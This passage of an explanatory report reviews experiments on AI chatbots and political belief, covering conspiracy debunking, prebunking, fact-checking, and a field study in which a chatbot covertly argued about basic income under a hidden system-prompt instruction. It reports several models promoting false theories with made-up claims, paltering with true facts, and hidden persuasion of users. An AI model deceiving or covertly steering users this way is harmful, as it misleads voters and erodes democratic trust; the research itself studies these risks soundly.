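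Participants' impressions of the models did little to protect them from being persuaded. In the first two studies, they rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that refuted it, and as no more biased. This may be because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that agreed confirmed their judgement. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, but political identification made no reliable difference.

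The first study's rise of 13.6 points equals 1.19 SD, compared with 0.17 SD from eight fraud tweets. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers chose participants. They admitted only people with ratings between 25 and 75, which kept the SD to about 11 points. If the SD had been 25, the same rise would have been 0.54 SD. The tweet study by Berlinski and colleagues also used a different outcome, confidence in the whole electoral system, which is probably harder to change than a rating of one theory that a person already half believes.

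The theories may also spread less than these figures suggest. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

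### Telling the model to stay truthful

In the third study, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for a theory fell from 23% to 6%, and those arguments' effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds. The instruction didn't detectably weaken its arguments against theories.

Part of this improvement came about because the model didn't promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

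A model can therefore promote a false theory with mostly true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of truthful statements to mislead, and the answer about the vote count is an example. An instruction to be accurate can stop a model from inventing a witness, but it doesn't necessarily stop it from leaving out the jammed scanner. To prevent that, a developer would have to make the model check whether its facts support the conclusion a reader will draw from them.

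When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, without telling it to be truthful, it still argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each tried to promote the theory in at least 88% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made for it were false. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but safeguards don't automatically produce this behaviour.

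### Correcting the damage

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory was told afterward that it had probably given them false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to 6 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3 points below its starting level.

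This correction worked much better than the correcting tweets did, but the conditions were close to ideal. It came within minutes, from a model that had access to exactly what the participant had read. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out, and a later fact-check would probably address only some of the claims. The studies also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because the researchers corrected everyone for ethical reasons.

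### Warnings before a rumour arrives

Linegar and colleagues tested prebunking, which means warning people in advance. Their experiment included 5,432 registered voters and ran in the last two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article. GPT-4o wrote the text for both.

The warnings were about either rumours that non-citizens' votes had swayed elections in Arizona and Nevada, or rumours that the electoral rolls were full of dead people and impossibly old voters. The control group received material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

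| Effect of the warning on a 0–10 scale | Before the election | About a week after it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours it covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other set of rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The effects on belief in rumours were small, but they lasted and extended to rumours the warning hadn't mentioned. After reading the articles, people who had received no warning believed the rumours slightly more, while people who had received one believed them slightly less. Articles seemed to work about as well as chatbots, but so few people read one that the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

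The gain in confidence was narrower. It was significant for the national count but not for people's own ballots or their county's, and it had largely faded by the second survey. Linegar and colleagues attribute the fading to the winner effect, people's tendency to trust an election more when their side wins. After Donald Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to Democrats', several times the effect of the warning. In 2020, the result had lowered confidence on the losing side. *Suspicious Minds* reports that voters who hadn't expected to lose lowered their rating of the election's integrity by about half a point more than those who had expected to.

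A warning would be most valuable if it protected the trust of people whose candidate then lost. Among Democrats, whose candidate lost in 2024, the warning's estimated effect on confidence after the election was 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.34. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the warning helped them accept the result.

### Talking to people who already believe fraud claims

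In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report two experiments, run before the same election, with 1,802 Republicans who already believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Participants explained what they thought had happened, and GPT-4 Turbo replied to each person's reasons.

Compared with a conversation about cats and dogs, this led to a 3.6-point drop (out of 100) in their belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result and a 4.4-point drop in their confidence in the specific claim they had described. In the other experiment, the tailored conversation had a similar advantage over a model that simply told people they were wrong. Adapting the arguments to a person's values brought no additional benefit.

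These changes were modest, and after the tailored conversation the average participant still put the likelihood that fraud had changed the result at about 75 out of 100. According to the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy*, the strongest believers changed most, but most analyses in the supplement found no reliable relationship between initial belief and the size of the effect. The conversations also didn't significantly change whether people expected a fair count in 2024, so, as with the warnings, it was easier to weaken a specific rumour than to restore confidence in the next election.

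Providing more information may help raise trust. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that giving Republicans a large volume of balanced facts durably raised their general confidence in US elections and their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections had been free of widespread fraud. This fits the finding that models that make more factual claims tend to be more persuasive.

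Evidence and reasoning also matter, not only volume. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible components of AI debunking one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 believers in various conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, the ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points. Telling the model not to use evidence or reasoning cut the reduction to 3.8 points.

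Removing other ingredients did not detectably weaken the effect. The model did about as well when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, and when it made a third fewer claims. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of these ingredients may matter a little. But the results suggest that a well-informed election official could achieve much the same effect by answering a voter's actual objection with evidence.

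### AI fact-checkers and trust in news

People also ask chatbots whether a news story is true. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two experiments on this with 705 US adults. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

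| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The chatbot's politics made little difference, even though most participants recognised which way it leaned. But in the first experiment, when a true headline was politically distant from the participant, a chatbot that also seemed politically distant raised trust somewhat less than a more moderate one did.

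Both chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the experiment, the chatbot and whether the headline was true. They had instructions to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, which a general chatbot may not do.

The experiments had no separate control group, so the chatbots may not account for all of the change. Participants also rated the information in a headline, not the outlet that published it or the press in general. A fact-checker that kept misjudging one newspaper's accurate stories might eventually lower trust in that newspaper, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

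### Courts, police and health agencies

Most of this evidence concerns elections and news. The closest test of trust in the police is in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports two experiments, one with 472 people in the days after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and one with 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conspiracy theories about Kirk's death included a cover-up by law enforcement.

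In both experiments, a chatbot that disputed participants' theories lowered belief in them by about seven points out of 100, compared with an unrelated conversation. After Kirk's death, it also raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points, though not significantly more than a fact sheet did. It had no detectable effect on trust in the official explanation of the attack on Trump, perhaps because no clear explanation existed yet.

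Because little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than it did with older theories. It more often advised caution while facts were scarce, or asked people what would change their minds. A chatbot could do the same on election night if counting stops and no one yet knows why.

None of the researchers above report effects on trust in courts, police forces or health agencies as institutions. Many of the conspiracy theories in the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues accuse a government of something terrible, but the researchers measured belief in the theory, not trust in the government, and a person can believe one official explanation without trusting the institution that gave it. The findings about elections may not apply to other institutions, because every election gives the losing side a reason to doubt the count, whereas most people have no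 stake in most court rulings.

### Whether distrust keeps people from voting

These chatbot experiments don't show that lowering trust reduces turnout, though distrust could plausibly keep people from voting. Berlinski and colleagues left the effect of fraud claims on turnout to future research. Hopkins and colleagues found that reducing belief in fraud made no detectable difference to participants' stated likelihood of voting in 2024, but that likelihood already averaged above 90, which left little room for a rise.

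Evidence from a real election suggests that fraud allegations have a small effect on turnout. PsyPost's *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* describes a study of Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021, two months after Trump began alleging that the presidential election was stolen. Turnout fell modestly among Trump's supporters and returned to normal in later elections. Other features of the runoffs may also have contributed to the drop.

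Distrust may affect how people vote more than whether they do. *Trust in Government or in Technology* describes an experiment that led some people to distrust voting technology and others to trust it. On a 0–10 scale, the distrustful group was 4.1 points less willing to vote online but 1.7 points more willing to vote in person. Distrust of the government also made people much less willing to vote online, but had no significant effect on their willingness to vote in person.

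A rumour about postal ballots might lead some voters to vote in person instead. Most would lose only time, but a voter who has to work late on election day might not be able to vote at all.

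## How much hidden influence survives in everyday use

Outside experiments, nobody arranges for people to discuss politics with a chatbot. If a voter spends the month before a mayoral election asking a chatbot about her lease, a skin rash and a soup recipe, it has few natural openings to mention the election, even if it has hidden instructions to favour the current mayor.

### From a slanted model to an election

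A slanted model can change an election only if people use it, the subject comes up, the model takes the opening, the resulting exchange changes somebody's mind, and the change lasts until the vote. The average effect on the electorate is roughly a product:

> share of voters who use the model × chance that the subject arises × chance that the model uses the opening × effect of each exposure × share of the effect that remains on election day

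Suppose a fifth of voters use the model, and the subject it is biased on comes up for half of them. The model gives a biased answer in 40% of those cases, each exposure shifts opinion by five points, and 30% of that shift lasts. The average effect across all voters is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 × 0.3, or 0.06 points. Quoting only the five-point shift would overstate this effect by a factor of about 80.

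The terms also affect one another. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than most, and they tend to have firmer opinions. A model that expresses its bias at every opportunity reaches more people, but the bias is easier to notice. Multiplying estimates from separate studies can therefore mislead, and measuring several terms together in ordinary use is better.

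### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested hidden persuasion on one policy. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences so that the new one would feel familiar.

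After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. In one group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work. For participants with no view, the researchers chose the side at random. The chatbot was to raise the policy briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fit the conversation. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they also had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income.

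The researchers chose basic income, a subject on which covert persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have settled opinions about it, and it can come up naturally when people discuss jobs, money or AI. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, since a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. After eight weeks, 2,566 of them answered three questions about basic income. The table gives effects in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

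| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for, or opposition to, a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
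| Increase in the feeling that it was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden advocacy. The effect of the hidden advocacy is statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for a change in one direction, and its two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. The researchers also asked one of the three questions in seven weekly surveys. They found no detectable effect in any of them, and the estimates did not grow over time.

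### Where the persuasion was lost

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. A classifier judged that about 18 of each person's conversations contained a message that could have led the chatbot to raise basic income. The chatbot raised it in 11% of those, or about two conversations per person and 3.4% of all conversations. Even then, it didn't always argue its assigned side, and participants averaged only 1.2 conversations in which it did. When it was assigned to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits.

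After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of the policy, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention. They estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

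A biased model would have had even fewer chances to influence users on many other issues. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%, while economic problems came up in 1.8% and everyday money and work in 4.5%.

The figure of 0.034 SD is the effect of assignment, which includes people who never met the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers assumed that the hidden instruction could change opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the other 49% did not move at all, then:

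> 0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those exposed + 0.49 × 0
>
> effect on those exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The result using unrounded numbers is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. If hedged mentions also moved some people, the true figure is lower.

Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference between covert and overt persuasion. It halved the covert effect, but even people who had seen the argument changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the overt conversation. A likely reason is that the covert exposure was slight. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one, and the user was usually trying to get something else done.

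Fading of the effect over time may explain some of the rest. About a quarter of the final respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the previous 24 hours. The effect of assignment among them was 0.099 SD, compared with 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. These groups depend on what people happened to discuss, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Repetition didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence about the effect of a more persistent chatbot, because the two groups differed by only about one conversation.

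In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers made sure the subject would arise by paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot either covertly defended social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The covert version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the effect on basic income. About 60% of that shift remained after three weeks, but by nine weeks it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers cancelled a planned four-week follow-up survey on basic income because the initial effect was so small, so it isn't known how long that effect lasted.

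### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and that it was trying to persuade them. Both differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues argue that steering users has a commercial cost because it may drive some of them away. Their evidence is weak. The differences only just reached significance after the researchers corrected for testing several questions. Covert persuasion didn't detectably change trust in the platform or the number of messages people sent, although paying people for weekly use could have hidden a drop in enthusiasm. A company might accept a loss of this size if it cared enough about an election.

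The chatbot would probably put off more users if the company pushed harder. The overt conversation changed far more minds, but it also made people feel much more strongly that the chatbot was biased. The researchers also had a model generate overtly persuasive replies to the opening messages of covert conversations. A second model, trained to predict what users like, scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs. This suggests that people who ask for help with a budget don't want arguments about basic income, though no users rated the replies.

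### How far the result applies

The experiment's design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers picked one obscure policy, paid people to use the chatbot and redesigned the home page when exposure lagged. A voter's opinion of a presidential candidate should be harder to change.

Other features of the study may have led it to understate how much influence a determined company could have. The bias came only from a deliberately restrained instruction in the system prompt. The model wasn't also trained to argue more persuasively, and the instruction didn't restrict it to biased sources. Participants had also consented to a study in which they might see persuasive information, which may have made some of them more wary.

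The sample could skew the result in either direction. Half of those assigned were registered Democrats and only 16% were Republicans. The participants voted more than other registrants, and the researchers had invited nearly five million people to recruit them.

The experiment also tested only one kind of slant. A company could instead slightly favour one party in every political answer, as a search summary or voting guide might. This slant would work whenever a user asked about politics, so it wouldn't need to steer conversations towards a chosen subject. But it would change many more answers, and outsiders could detect it more easily. The experiment also didn't measure votes for candidates, turnout or institutional trust.

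### How many people ask about elections

A chatbot has the most opportunity to influence a vote when the user raises the election, but surveys differ widely on how many people do. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots to get election information. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put the figure at 40%.

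Part of the difference comes from the questions. Pew asked about current use of chatbots. Its survey ran from 12 to 18 October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026), so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot about the election in the last two weeks of the campaign. AP-NORC's figure includes people who only planned to use AI, and some respondents may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that about 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches for a candidate's name and reads the summary might answer yes to a question about AI and no to one about chatbots.

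Estimates of chatbot use also depend on who is sampled. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), 93% of 2,002 UK adults had used a chatbot, but an Ipsos study that it cites put the figure at 58%. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, but recruited it from an online panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with new software than other people of the same age. A figure as high as 40% for election use could reflect a broad question, a sample like this one, or both.

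Company records show a much smaller number because they count conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms, which is similar to the 0.51% in the Claude app.

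A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 80 in eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, users will average 0.41 such conversations each over that period. If these were spread among users at random, about 34% of users would have at least one. If everyone who discussed elections did so four times, only 10% of users would have any. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with Pew's and with much higher ones.

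The share of conversations about elections also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September level. The company's 2024 figure rose less, from under 0.5% to just over 1% in the weeks before the election, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The two years aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 figure covered several weeks and all the company's products, including its developer interface.

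Claude's users may also be unusual. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from three surveys in March and April 2026 that between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the previous week. Records from ChatGPT or AI search summaries, which reach a broader public, might look quite different.

### From a change of opinion to a margin

In Marta's city, 50,000 people voted and the challenger won by 400. Suppose a fifth of them, 10,000 people, had used a chatbot that covertly favoured the mayor, and it shifted their votes by one percentage point, the estimated covert effect on support for a basic income payment. A hundred people would have switched from the challenger to the mayor.

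Each of them takes a vote away from the challenger and gives one to the mayor, so the challenger's lead shrinks by 200 votes, or 0.4 points:

> change in margin = 2 × share of voters who use the model × shift among them
>
> = 2 × 0.20 × 1 point = 0.4 points

Persuading the same hundred people to stay at home would have shrunk the lead by only 100 votes, because the mayor would have gained none.

The estimate of one point is very uncertain. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of its confidence interval.

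| Shift among users (points) | Votes switched to the mayor | Change in margin (votes) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | −160 | −320 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.4 |
| 3.7 | 370 | 740 | 1.48 |

The mayor wins if the true effect is at the top of the interval, but if it is at the bottom, the persuasion backfires and the challenger wins by 720 votes. A study with the same design would need about 37,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of one point. An effect that could decide a close election can therefore be too small for even a large field experiment to detect.

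The 0.4-point figure is probably too high. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each participant's view, so nearly everyone had an opinion that it could reverse. If half the users already supported the mayor, a chatbot campaigning for the mayor could win over only the other half, and the change in the margin would fall to about 0.2 points. Users also divide their time among several companies' products. On the same assumptions, a slant in a model used by 4.4% of voters, the highest of Epoch AI's estimates for Claude, would move the margin by less than 0.1 points.

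The one-point estimate already includes participants whose chatbot never mentioned the policy, so multiplying it by Pew's 8% would count low exposure twice. The 8% can instead be used to estimate the effect of openly persuasive answers on people who ask about the election. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, a conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot raised stated votes for Kamala Harris by 2.1 points. If all 8% had such a conversation, every changed vote was a switch from Donald Trump, and the effect lasted until the election, the margin would move by about 0.3 points.

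### Why sceptics expect little

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. The large effects some people predicted for 2024 did not appear, and traditional influences such as politicians' own falsehoods mattered more. Voters come to a campaign with party loyalties, group identities and experiences that one more message rarely changes.

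*Don't Panic (Yet)* draws its best evidence from political advertising. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which the paper quotes, found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Researchers who removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

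These results are a good reason to doubt that repeating a message will eventually persuade voters. But people know what a political advertisement is and can ignore it, whereas a user who asks a chatbot a question wants to read the answer. The 2024 elections are also a poor test of slanted chatbots, because much of the concern that year was about deepfakes and targeted advertising, fewer people used chatbots, and nobody had randomly assigned voters to use a slanted chatbot for a whole campaign.

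In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) focus on how hard it is to get people to listen. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, they compared chatbots with videos made by people. On whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect, and over half of each effect remained after five weeks. In the second experiment, which used real campaign advertisements on three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements.

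These chatbots were versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since beaten expert human persuaders. The researchers' figures on the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot are more useful today. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. If one in twenty conversations permanently changed someone's mind, the cost per persuaded voter was $74. Paying people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them from a survey panel reduced it to $48. Video advertising cost $100 per persuaded voter.

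The lower cost of chatbots in these figures depends heavily on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement is only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey experiment, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and that chatbots are just as effective in real life. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect in real life.

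It is also hard to get many people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. People may also have been more willing to respond because the invitation carried a university's name rather than a campaign's.

### Why the effect could be larger in future

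A campaign that has to recruit strangers must pay to find an audience. A company with a popular chatbot already has one, and its users start the conversations themselves. The company could slant millions of answers with a few lines in a system prompt, at almost no extra cost. Velez and colleagues tried to imitate this situation, so their experiment is a better guide to a company's influence than the prices of Meta advertisements.

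Canvassers for opposing candidates partly cancel each other out, but a hidden instruction in a single model serving millions of people pushes every user in the same direction. In an electorate of 150 million, a one-point shift among a fifth of voters would mean 300,000 switched votes. Even if only half of those users could be won over, 150,000 votes would switch and the margin would change by 300,000. Competing models could also cancel each other out if they leaned in different directions, but many American models lean the same way.

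Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. A company wouldn't need to know in advance which election will be close, because its model could slant its answers in every race. If 400 races had margins spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, four of them would fall within 0.4 points, and the slant might reverse the two or so in which the candidate the model favours was behind. How much those seats matter depends on how evenly the parties divide the legislature.

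More Americans now get news from chatbots than in 2025 (*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner, 2026). *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026) describes voters who ask AI to research their ballots and even to decide for them. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data, found that users mostly get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and seek more information near elections.

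These conversations could have more influence than the September averages suggest because of their timing. The effect of a slanted answer on election morning has only hours to fade before the polls close. The basic income experiment ended about a month before the midterms, before election questions peaked. But many late questions are about how to vote, and many of the people asking have already chosen a candidate.

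A model's hidden bias may have the most influence in obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on better-known contests. Voters tend to have weaker opinions about judicial races and ballot measures, and party labels often give them less guidance. A biased model might therefore have a noticeable effect on who becomes a county judge, even if it has almost none on a presidential race.

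Familiarity might also make a chatbot more persuasive. A chatbot that has helped someone through a divorce has a lot of personal information about them, and they may trust it more than participants in a survey experiment trust an unfamiliar one. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of regular chatbot users in their UK sample used one for personal and emotional support. Between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects including elections, health and the law.

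Researchers have started to study such relationships over time. *Tailored to You* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), for example, examines the long-term effects of personalisation. The basic income experiment is an early test of whether trust increases political influence. During the first four weeks, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Covert persuasion then moved people who trusted it by 0.060 SD and people who didn't by 0.021 SD. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and even the larger effect is small. But the experiment lasted only three months and used a research chatbot, so it can't show what happens after years with a chatbot that remembers everything a user has told it.

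## Warnings, audits and rules

Voters can discount an answer they suspect is slanted, outsiders can test the model for slant, the developer can try to train the slant out, and a government can penalise the developer. The developer holds most of the information the others need, including the full system prompt, the training records and the logs of real conversations.

### Warning people about a model's party

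*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot's arguments after reading that it is biased against their party. The participants were 2,144 Americans who each believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and not to make anything up.

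Just before the conversation, one group saw no message, and a second read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT's training text leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group read the same message along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw one of Altman with Donald Trump.

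Agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, by 0.93 among those who read about the training text, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The shorter message therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the longer one by 28% (16% to 40%). Without a message, 34% of people gave up the claim entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the longer one. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

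The transcripts show that people kept paying attention to a source even when they distrusted it. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the participant who argued more, or who was more dismissive. People who had seen the longer message wrote more and argued more, but they were not clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the message prompted them to defend their own side.

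Arguing back is sensible when a chatbot is slanted, but this one was trying to correct mistakes. If the economists are right, the warning therefore left people less accurate than they would have been without it. Suppose ten conversations would each change someone's opinion by five points, nine of them accurately and one misleadingly. A warning that cuts every change by 28% would prevent 12.6 points of accurate change and 1.4 points of misleading change.

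A politician could also use such a message to discredit a fair model. The messages about Altman were true and both photographs were genuine, yet they made the same company look like an ally of the Democrats to one group and an ally of Trump to the other. The warning worked about equally well on supporters of both parties. A mayor who disliked a chatbot's accurate account of the city's budget could probably find a similar photograph and use it to discredit the chatbot.

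### Warning people about persuasion

A warning doesn't have to mention a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short lesson explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In both experiments, the model argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

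In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The opinions of those who had read the warning shifted 1.8 points less on a 100-point scale than the opinions of those who hadn't (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, with an interval that just includes zero. A warning that also disclosed which side the model would argue for reduced the shift by a similar amount (3.5 points).

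Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%), but that figure may be too high for some conversations. When they averaged the effects in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which opinions moved without a warning. The two averages can differ because they weight topics differently. One possible explanation for the gap is that warnings remove a larger share of small changes than of large ones, though the researchers found no sign that the percentage varied between topics.

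The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI (a fall of 0.8 points out of 100), which suggests it didn't make them suspicious of everything a chatbot tells them. But the experiments used issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't show whether the warning would also make accurate corrections less persuasive. Encouragingly, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers in conspiracy theories that a model would try to change their minds, the model was about as persuasive as it was without that disclosure. Perhaps knowing a model's aim weakens one-sided arguments more than strong evidence, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

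The wording may explain why this warning worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice did not. Their notice described bias as a flaw that remains despite efforts to produce balanced answers, and called AI systems "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand's warning described a possible motive. Research on advertising and persuasion suggests people resist more when they recognise someone is trying to influence them. The studies also differed in topics and models, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

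Earlier evidence that knowing about AI protects people is much weaker. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the opinions of people who said they knew more about AI shifted somewhat less, but only on one of the two types of policy. These people may also know more about politics or hold firmer opinions, so their knowledge of AI may not be what protected them. Findings that AI is less persuasive to people who distrust it have the same problem. Orchinik and Rand avoided this problem by assigning the warning at random, and they also found a clearer effect. A reminder at the right moment may protect people more than general knowledge of AI does.

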